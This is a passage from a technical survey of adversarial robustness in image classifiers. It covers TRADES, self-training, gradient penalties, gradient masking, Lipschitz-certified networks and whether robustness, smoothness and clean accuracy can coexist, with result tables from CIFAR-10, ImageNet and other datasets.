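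In this setting, the robust loss in the proof is the largest squared difference between the output on an input and the output on a perturbed copy of it. Zuo and colleagues penalize the same quantity in models that predict a number. Robust self-training reduces it to zero, so the predictions don't change under the allowed perturbations. The paper that *ARCH* cites for mutual exclusion therefore proves that, under its assumptions, a model can be robust and have perfectly smooth predictions without losing clean accuracy.

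### The results on CIFAR-10

They tested the method on neural networks with 500,000 additional unlabelled photographs, ten times the size of the labelled training set. The attack was PGD with a max-norm radius of 8/255:

| Training method | Extra images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 0.8% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training | no | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| TRADES | no | 55.4% | 84.0% |
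| Ordinary self-training | yes | 0.3% | 96.4% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training with self-training | yes | 58.5% | 91.8% |
| TRADES with self-training | yes | 63.1% | 89.7% |

Self-training raised robust accuracy by 12.7 points and clean accuracy by 4.5 points for adversarial training, and by 7.7 and 5.7 points for TRADES. If robust and clean accuracy were mutually exclusive, no method could improve both. The size of the gains is less certain, because PGD was the only attack used. The figures for plain adversarial training also match those that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, so differences in set-up may account for part of the improvement.

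The highest clean accuracy among the robust networks was 91.8%, still 3.4 points below ordinary training. The comparison is fairer if the ordinary network is also trained on the extra images, which raises its clean accuracy to 96.4% and widens the gap to 4.6 points.

Of the methods in the table, robust consistency training is the closest to adversarial regularization. It extends VAT and, unlike self-training, doesn't first predict labels for the unlabelled images. Although it used these extra images, its robust accuracy was only 1.1 points higher than that of TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower. TRADES with self-training used the same images and beat robust consistency training by 6.6 points in robust accuracy and 6.5 points in clean accuracy, which suggests that the predicted labels mattered a great deal.

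This row also weakens the assumed link between smoothing and clean accuracy. The smoothness penalty here produced a robust network with unusually low clean accuracy, whereas VAT's penalty, with a radius tuned for clean accuracy, had raised it.

At smaller radii, the cost to clean accuracy was lower. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network, for which ordinary training gave 94.63% clean accuracy, and averaged the results over two runs:

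| Radius | Training method | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Adversarial training | 85.59% | 94.15% |
| 1/255 | Adversarial training with self-training | 88.74% | 95.58% |
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 77.87% | 92.69% |
| 2/255 | Adversarial training with self-training | 83.50% | 95.15% |

With self-training, the robust networks were more accurate on clean images than the ordinary one, though the ordinary one wasn't trained on the unlabelled images. Without self-training, doubling the radius increased the loss of clean accuracy from about half a point to nearly two points.

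The trade-off also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width or height, ordinary training gave 0.2% robust accuracy and 94.6% clean accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised robust accuracy to 73.9% and clean accuracy to 95.0%, without extra images. Adding self-training raised them further, to 75.1% and 95.8%. Photographs of the same object often differ in angle and position, so learning to ignore such changes plausibly helps with ordinary test images too.

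### Two claims to test

Two claims in the sentence from *ARCH* need separate evidence. The first is that smoothness and robustness conflict. Testing this requires measuring the smoothness of different models and subjecting them to strong attacks, because a model trained for smoothness may still have small margins or weaknesses that gradient-based attacks miss.

The second claim is that robustness and clean accuracy conflict. The toy problems prove that they can, and the CIFAR-10 results show a loss of clean accuracy that shrinks with extra data and smaller perturbations. Whether any of that loss is unavoidable depends on whether real classes lie far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust, and whether training can find that classifier.

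## Do smooth predictions protect against attacks?

TRADES and robust consistency training both defend a network by penalizing changes in its output, so a smooth network can also be robust. But how much the output can change before the predicted class changes depends on the margin, and a penalty that makes a network smoother may also shrink the margin.

### How smoothness and margin combine

Suppose no class score changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input. A perturbation of size ε can then lower the true class's score by at most Lε and raise any other score by at most Lε. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2Lε, so a correct prediction can't flip if

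$$\text{margin} > 2L\varepsilon$$

With L = 10 and ε = 0.03, the right side of the condition, 2Lε, is 0.6. An image with a margin of 0.8 is safe, because a gap of at least 0.2 remains after the worst perturbation. An image with a margin of 0.4 isn't guaranteed to be safe, but it may still be robust, since the two scores might never move at the full rate in opposite directions. Dividing the margin by 2L gives the radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change, which is 0.04 for the first image and 0.02 for the second.

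The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this condition for other norms. If L instead limits the Euclidean length of the change in the whole list of scores, the factor 2 becomes √2, because two scores can't both change by the full Lε without exceeding that limit.

Making a network smoother therefore helps only if its margins don't shrink in proportion. Dividing every score by 10 makes a network ten times smoother, but it also divides every margin by 10, so the safe radius stays the same. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make this point about temperature scaling, a common way to correct a network's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a constant.

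A large margin doesn't protect a network either if its predictions aren't smooth. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The other network is designed to keep L at or below 1. Its margin is only 0.34, about a thirtieth of the ordinary network's, but its prediction is safe up to a distance of about 0.24.

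### Penalizing the gradient

The most direct way to train for smoothness is to penalize the gradient at each clean image, which doesn't require generating attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) penalized the gradient of the loss. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) penalized the Jacobian, the matrix containing the gradient of every class score, so their penalty doesn't depend on the label.

According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the penalty improved accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from other networks. They also found that people rated the remaining mistakes as more plausible than those of other defended networks. Transferred examples are a fairly weak test, though, because they don't exploit the defended network's own weaknesses.

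A small loss gradient can also be misleading. In the earlier logistic example, the score was 2x₁ + x₂ and the input was (1, 0.5). With a positive label, the absolute values of the loss gradient sum to 0.228. Multiplying the score by 4 makes the score's gradient four times larger, but reduces this sum to about 0.0005 because the classifier now gives the positive label a probability close to 1. The decision boundary hasn't moved, so the input is as easy to attack as before.

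Despite this weakness, a loss-gradient penalty can work well on a large scale. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained an ImageNet classifier on unperturbed images only, minimizing

$$0.8\,L(f(x),y)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\|_1$$

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Apart from the weights, this is the first-order approximation to adversarial training in the max norm.

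They used a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, and started from a version that already classified ImageNet well. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network adversarially with three-step PGD at radius 4/255. AutoAttack gave these robust accuracies:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
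| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at radius 4/255, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy was smaller at the other two radii, but adversarial training might have done better there if it had used those radii during training. Increasing the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

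One batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 seconds with adversarial training and 0.75 seconds with ordinary training. The penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training. It took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training because the computer has to calculate the gradient with respect to the image and then how that gradient depends on the weights.

### Why earlier gradient penalties did worse

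Earlier gradient penalties had given inconclusive or poor results on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies between its layers. Many older networks use ReLUs, whose graph has a sharp corner at zero, while the Swin Transformer uses a function that bends gradually.

To test this explanation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a ResNet-50, an older type of image network, and replaced its ReLUs with one of two smooth functions, GELU or SiLU. They then trained each version with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training:

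| Training method | Activation | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by about 23 points under the gradient penalty, but by only one point under adversarial training. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps between pieces. The penalty can therefore change abruptly as the weights change, so small training steps may fail to reduce it. Because of these jumps, the gradient at an image may also be a poor guide to how the network behaves a short distance away.

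Even with a smooth activation function, training could collapse unless it used an optimizer that adapts its step sizes and started with a very small learning rate. The need for these conditions may help explain the earlier failures, though the gradient penalty in Zhang and colleagues' comparison probably failed because it was too weak, not because training collapsed.

The direction of the gradient also matters. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues rewarded a network for concentrating the gradients of its class scores on the edges in the image, without penalizing the size of the gradients. The network reached 35.02% robust accuracy at radius 4/255, with 76.80% clean accuracy. The training may have made the gradients smaller indirectly, so this result doesn't show that edge alignment protects a network whose predictions aren't smooth.

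### Defences that hide the gradient

Gradient masking can occur when the gradient is zero, random or unrepresentative of what happens slightly further from the input. A gradient-based attack can then fail even when adversarial examples lie nearby.

A classifier might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before processing the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to move in. But changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. An attacker can find useful changes by trying them out, or by calculating gradients on a copy of the network without the rounding step.

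Gradient masking can affect individual images in ordinary networks too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD on 10,000 ImageNet images, and it still classified 0.25% of them correctly. The average size of the loss gradient was 0.030 on these images and 3,021 on the others. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%, so PGD had probably failed on the 0.25% because their gradients were too small to follow. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its average gradient size was 11.78 on images it still classified correctly under PGD and 86.82 on the others, so its resistance to PGD looks more like real stability.

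The best-known example of a smoothness penalty failing is adversarial logit pairing, introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). The method combines adversarial training with a penalty on the difference between a network's logits, or raw scores, for a clean image and for its perturbed copy. The TRADES penalty is similar but compares probabilities.

The original paper on adversarial logit pairing reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a targeted PGD attack, in which the attacker tries to make the network choose a particular wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the defence again under the same rules and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Almost all the apparent robustness came from the weakness of the first attack. Robust accuracy usually means accuracy against an attacker who will accept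 any wrong class. That attacker has an easier task, so this network's robust accuracy can't be higher than 0.6%.

Two other methods from the same work need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the scores of two randomly chosen clean images. Logit squeezing penalizes large scores. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), each seemed to increase robustness, even though clean logit pairing often pulls together the scores of images from different classes.

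The margin condition gives a reason to doubt those gains. Bringing the scores for a cat and a lorry closer together makes the two harder to tell apart, and shrinking all the scores reduces the margins as well as the slopes. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) argues that such methods can make attacks fail without making the network robust.

The same doubt applies to label smoothing, which discourages very large margins. By itself, it provided almost no protection when Chiron and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Accuracy was 0.57%, compared with 0.28% for ordinary training and 61.88% for PGD adversarial training. Label smoothing may still help as part of another defence, as it perhaps did in ARoW.

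Testers can check for gradient masking in several ways. A one-step attack shouldn't do more harm than a well-tuned attack with many steps, and an attack that doesn't use gradients shouldn't beat one that does. Robust accuracy should also approach zero as the perturbation radius grows, since a large enough change can turn any image into another. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran this last check with 100-step PGD at radii up to 32/255, and their gradient-penalized network passed. AutoAttack also includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so masking is an unlikely explanation for the network's robust accuracy of 51.58%.

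### Does adversarial training smooth a network?

Adversarial training seems to produce stable outputs, though it doesn't explicitly require them. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, adversarially trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at three max-norm perturbation radii and examined the weight matrix of each layer. The singular values of a weight matrix are the amounts by which it stretches a change in its input along different directions.

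In most layers, training at a larger radius made the singular values more equal. If a layer stretches changes by 3 in one direction and by 1 in another, and training changes both values to 2, the layer can amplify a perturbation by at most 2 instead of 3. Equal singular values don't guarantee smoothness, since a matrix could stretch every direction by 100. The more equal values support the paper's account mainly because the margins on test images also varied less.

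As the training radius grew, those margins became concentrated around zero, robust accuracy rose, and clean accuracy fell. The margin condition explains how a network can become more robust while its margins shrink. If L falls from 10 to 2 and the margin on an image falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the safe radius grows from 0.02 to 0.05. But some images whose margins were already small may end up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Wen and colleagues argue that this is how smoothing reduces clean accuracy. Their networks also had a smaller gap between training and test performance, so adversarial training improved generalization in that sense even though it lowered clean accuracy.

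Networks with quite different margins and smoothness can reach similar robust accuracy. *Bridged adversarial training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared standard adversarial training with TRADES on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Robust accuracy under 50-step PGD was 53.94% for adversarial training and 52.98% for TRADES. The adversarially trained network had larger margins than the TRADES network, with many close to the maximum of 1, but its predictions were less smooth, meaning that its probabilities changed more under attack.

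One explanation for the difference is the KL penalty in TRADES. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed copy, for a KL divergence of 0.226. Training can reduce the divergence by raising the perturbed probability, which makes the network more robust, or by lowering the clean one. If the clean probability falls to 0.8 while the perturbed one stays at 0.6, the divergence drops to 0.092, but the margin between the two classes on the clean image falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

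Kim and colleagues prove that the gradient of the penalty contains a component that pushes the clean margin down whenever the attack lowers the probability of the true class. The proof doesn't rule out that other components cancel this effect, so they measured the full gradient after each epoch of training on CIFAR-10 and found that the penalty did push the margin down. VAT avoids the direct form of this problem because it holds the clean output fixed while updating the weights.

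They propose bridged adversarial training, which places intermediate images between the clean image and its perturbed copy and penalizes the change in prediction at each step. In the example, an intermediate probability of 0.75 splits the divergence of 0.226 into two parts that total 0.122. The pull on the clean probability falls by nearly 40%, while the penalty still covers the whole path. They report better robustness, especially at large radii, where the conflict between the two terms is greatest. On handwritten digits, TRADES training at a radius of 0.4 or more had left clean accuracy high but produced no robustness.

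### Turning smoothness into a guarantee

The margin condition proves robustness once L has a known upper limit. Such a limit is easy to calculate for networks made of standard layers, but it is usually far too high to be useful. If a network applies its layers one after another, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of about one million. If every layer has a constant of 1, the limit is also 1, whatever the network's depth.

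A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant equal to the matrix's largest singular value. Designers of Lipschitz-constrained networks therefore often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

- Add a penalty when a weight matrix is not orthogonal. This is simple, but the result is only approximately orthogonal, so the limit isn't strict.
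- Train unrestricted numbers and use a formula to turn them into an orthogonal matrix.
- Start with orthogonal matrices and choose every training update so that they remain orthogonal.

This scheme doesn't work for standard transformers, because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so there is no upper limit on how fast the output can change. Replacements for attention exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older kind of image network.

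A limit on L doesn't produce large margins by itself, so the training loss has to encourage them. One common method subtracts a fixed amount from the true class's score during training, so that score must exceed the others by more than that amount for the loss to be low. Testing then needs only one forward pass per image. Dividing the margin by √2 L gives a certificate, a radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction.

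Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a network's prediction is correct and certified at a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

Sampling can enforce smoothness with less computation but doesn't provide a certificate. Khan and colleagues added random noise to training images and penalized the network when its internal representation changed too quickly. On handwritten digits, their best model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD attacks at radius 0.20, where models without the constraint failed almost completely. Khan and colleagues describe this robustness as empirical because the random noise covers only a few points around each image.

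### How accurate are certified networks?

Certified networks have long had low accuracy on large datasets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, improved on this with a design that replaces both attention and convolution. Each block multiplies the features at every image position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them to neighbouring positions, and takes the absolute value of some of the results. None of these operations can increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs, so L is at most 1. Their results at three Euclidean radii were:

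| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The network in the second row has twice as many weights as the others and also trained on artificial images from a generative model, so the extra images don't account for the whole improvement.

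On full ImageNet, a version with two billion weights reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Another version, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Both clean accuracies are well below the roughly 77% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got from adversarial training and from the gradient penalty, neither of which gives a guarantee.

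The certified radii are also small compared with the changes allowed in the usual max-norm attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a Euclidean change of 36/255 spread evenly over them alters each by about two-thirds of a brightness step. A max-norm attack at 8/255 can move every value by eight steps, which gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than 12 times as far. The certified accuracies above are therefore not comparable with AutoAttack results at 8/255.

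Chiron and colleagues show how the limit on L affects accuracy. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several fixed limits and tested them in two ways, both with Euclidean radii:

| Limit on L | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
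| 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |

The smoothest network (L = 1) was worse than the network with L = 4 on every measure, including both measures of robustness. The limit affects what the network learns, not just the scale of its scores, since multiplying the scores by 4 would change neither its predictions nor its certificates. At L = 1 the network can't separate the scores enough to make confident predictions, so the loss stays high even on correctly classified images. Training then probably keeps adjusting the network to fit those images and does less to correct its mistakes. Above L = 4, looser limits raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

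*LiST* adjusts the limit L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this gave an L of about 35, with 86.59% clean accuracy and 34.52% certified accuracy at 36/255. Requiring larger margins during training lowered clean accuracy to 76.93% and raised certified accuracy to 63.06%. The method lets users choose a balance between clean and certified accuracy but doesn't remove the trade-off.

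A network can have low certified accuracy without being fragile. The network with L = 128 had a certified accuracy below 1% at radius 36/255, yet it classified nearly 33% of images correctly under AutoAttack at a radius more than three times as large. Part of that difference may come from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. But the limit on L applies to every possible input and assumes the worst case at every layer, so it can greatly overstate how fast the scores change around a particular image.

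Certificates can also be wrong when software calculates L incorrectly. Power iteration, the method that VAT uses to find the worst direction, approaches the largest singular value from below. If a program stops the iteration too early, it underestimates L and reports a safe radius that is too large. With a true L of 2 and an estimate of 1.6, the reported radius is 25% too large. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited flaws in a published certification program. It certified a digit classifier as robust on 98.42% of test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although the researchers could find adversarial examples within that radius.

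## Can one classifier be smooth, robust and accurate?

Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog differ by no more than twice the perturbation radius in any pixel. An attacker can then turn both into the same image, halfway between them, so any classifier will mislabel at least one. A classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust only if images from different classes always differ by more than twice the radius in at least one pixel.

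### How far apart are real classes?

Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four image collections. For each training image, and then for each test image, they found the closest training image with a different label, using the max norm. One collection, Restricted ImageNet, contains some of ImageNet's photographs, grouped into nine classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of a different class | Usual attack radius |
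|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack radius. SVHN is closest to the limit, with a distance of 0.094 against the required 0.062. The CIFAR-10 classes would stay separated at any radius below 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual 8/255.

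The figures leave out a few faulty images. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images because one image appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and another is clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, they set aside three images that each appear twice with different labels and two very noisy ones.

### A classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes allow a classifier that is smooth, accurate and robust all at once. Assume that images from different classes are always at least 2r apart. For each class i, the classifier computes the distance from the input x to the nearest image that could belong to that class, and divides it by r:

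$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)})}{r}$$

Here 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all possible images in class i. The classifier predicts the class with the lowest score.

The proof has three steps:

1. Moving an input by some distance changes its distance to any set by at most that amount. Each score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
2. A cat image has a score of 0 for "cat", because it belongs to that set. Its score for every other class is at least 2r/r = 2.
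3. A perturbation smaller than r changes each score by less than 1. The "cat" score stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the prediction doesn't change.

With the CIFAR-10 distances, r is 0.106. An attack of size 0.031 changes each score by at most 0.29, so the "cat" score is at most 0.29 and every other score is at least 1.71. This is the margin condition from the previous section, and the gap between classes provides the required margin.

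Building the classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and no learner has that information. If it uses only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training photograph of a dog than to any training photograph of a cat. This can happen even though the classes are separated, so the guarantee no longer holds.

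Yang and colleagues trained ordinary networks with access to the test images to check that such networks can represent this kind of classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images. This shows that the network is flexible enough to fit them, but it doesn't show that training could find a classifier that works on unseen images.

Another of their experiments shows that separation is weak evidence that a classifier can learn to label new images. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was still 0.125, about four times the attack radius. A smooth classifier could therefore fit those labels robustly, but it could predict the random label of a new image only by luck.

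Yang and colleagues use the theorem to answer Tsipras and colleagues, whose example with strong and weak features forces a trade-off. The classes in that example overlap, because the strong feature sometimes has the wrong sign and the weak ones can take any value. The example also assumes that the attacker can move each feature by at least twice the weak features' mean. It therefore doesn't prove a trade-off is unavoidable for separated image classes at the usual attack radii. Weak features could still cause a trade-off in practice if networks learn them more easily than robust features.

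### How do trained networks compare?

Yang and colleagues next compared the clean accuracy, robust accuracy and smoothness of several training methods. They tested robustness with ten-step PGD and measured smoothness by the average local Lipschitz constant, which is lower for smoother classifiers. The local-linearity penalty discourages the loss from curving around each image. The method labelled "clean plus adversarial loss" is robust self-training without its unlabelled images.

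| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 Lipschitz | Restricted ImageNet clean | Restricted ImageNet robust | Restricted ImageNet Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 | 93.47% | 7.89% | 32,228.51 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 | 88.51% | 62.14% | 886.75 |
| Local-linearity penalty | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 | 93.44% | 52.62% | 4,795.66 |
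| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 | 90.33% | 82.25% | 287.97 |
| Clean plus adversarial loss | 83.87% | 41.75% | 23.80 | 91.14% | 81.41% | 394.40 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 | 92.27% | 79.90% | 2,144.66 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 | 88.92% | 82.13% | 200.90 |

The more robust networks are generally much smoother than the ordinary one, but smoothness alone doesn't determine robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same Lipschitz constant, yet TRADES has twice the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 1 to 6 makes the TRADES network more than ten times smoother, but it raises robust accuracy by only 2.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4.

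A larger network trained on handwritten digits did well on all three measures. With TRADES and β = 6, it reached 99.59% clean accuracy, 98.73% robust accuracy and a Lipschitz constant of 1.36. Ordinary training gave 99.51%, 86.01% and 23.06. In a smaller network, the same TRADES setting reduced clean accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%, so part of the trade-off on digits came from the size of the network.

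On CIFAR-10, the main problem was generalization. The adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack, but only 43.51% of the test images. Its clean accuracy was also 16 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 6 points lower for the ordinary network.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce these gaps with dropout. The CIFAR-10 results without and with dropout were:

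| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.51% → 85.20% | 43.51% → 43.07% | 26.23 → 31.59 |
| Clean plus adversarial loss | 83.87% → 85.49% | 41.75% → 40.24% | 23.80 → 34.45 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% → 86.43% | 46.63% → 49.01% | 22.42 → 14.69 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% → 84.69% | 48.58% → 52.32% | 13.05 → 8.13 |

Dropout improved all three measures for TRADES. For the other two methods, it raised clean accuracy but made the networks less smooth and slightly less robust, which contradicts the paper's statement that dropout made every method smoother. On SVHN, dropout improved all three measures for every robust method. For TRADES with β = 3, for example, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%.

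Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent. The dropout results show that better training can raise both clean and robust accuracy, but the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 network was still more than seven points below that of the ordinarily trained network. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

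### A robust classifier that no one can learn

A good classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove this with a theorem they call "No Free Robustness". For any number of training examples, they construct a family of two-class problems with these properties:

- Every problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
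- A simple learning method always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
- Every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the family.

With 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, each input has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million possible patterns. A hidden table assigns a label to each pattern, and the family contains one problem for every possible table. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label.

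A learner can classify clean inputs perfectly by reading the sign of the last feature. An attacker can set that feature to zero with a tiny perturbation, which leaves only the pattern of the other 22 features. The training examples reveal the labels of at most 1.2% of the patterns. The learner can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most about 50.6%.

Someone who knew the table could classify every input robustly, because a perturbation smaller than 1 can't change the sign of any of the first 22 features. The classes are also well separated, because inputs with different labels have different patterns and so differ by 2 in at least one feature. By Yang and colleagues' theorem, a smooth classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy therefore exists, but no learning method can reliably find it from 50,000 examples.

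The theorem shows that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't guarantee that one can be learned, but it doesn't show that photographs are this hard to learn. Knowing the label of one pattern in the hidden table doesn't help predict the label of any other, whereas photographs of cats have much in common. People also recognize objects robustly after seeing only a small fraction of all possible images.

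Prach and Lampert also prove that enough data always suffices if a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded. If that classifier withstands max-norm changes of size δ to inputs with d values between 0 and 1, then

$$n \ge 37\left\lceil \frac{1}{\delta}\right\rceil^{d}$$

training examples give a nearest-neighbour classifier an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and δ = 0.106, that is 37 followed by 3,072 zeros. Real images may need far fewer examples, because they fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The guarantee is useless at this scale, though.

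### Does CIFAR-10 have the same problem?

Prach and Lampert tested whether a milder version of this problem occurs with real images. They trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, keeping the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 by about five percentage points. Increasing computation without adding data helped much less.

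Lack of capacity didn't explain the low test accuracy. One of their networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, with certificates at a radius as large as 1, but did much worse on test images. They also built a design that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training loss. The design could generalize well on clean images, but they found no way to train it to do so robustly.

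They then checked whether CIFAR-10 contains useful features that are too small for a robust classifier to use. Principal components are directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Prach and Lampert kept only some of the 3,072 components of each image and trained an ordinary network on the result:

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
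| 1–16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | about 74% | 86% |

The first 16 components contain most of the variation but predict the class of a new image poorly. The components after the first 512 contain only 2% of the variation, yet a classifier can reach 85% accuracy with them. Even the last 1,024 give 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. Because these signals are small, an attacker can easily disturb them.

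The last row combines large features that generalize poorly with small ones that generalize well, much like the hidden-table problem. Ordinary training reached 86% clean accuracy on these images, but robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy.

These results support Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion that networks get some of their accuracy from fragile features, since CIFAR-10 contains such features and a network can learn them. The results don't measure how much an ordinary network relies on these features when it sees the complete images.

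### Perturbations that stay realistic

Adversarial training may need more data partly because it trains networks on images that would never occur naturally. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) think of realistic images as lying on a thin surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible pixel values. An attack can move an image along this surface or away from it.

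To study a surface they knew exactly, they took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. They attacked a classifier with PGD and searched for the realistic letter closest to each adversarial example. The closest letter was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly straight off the surface.

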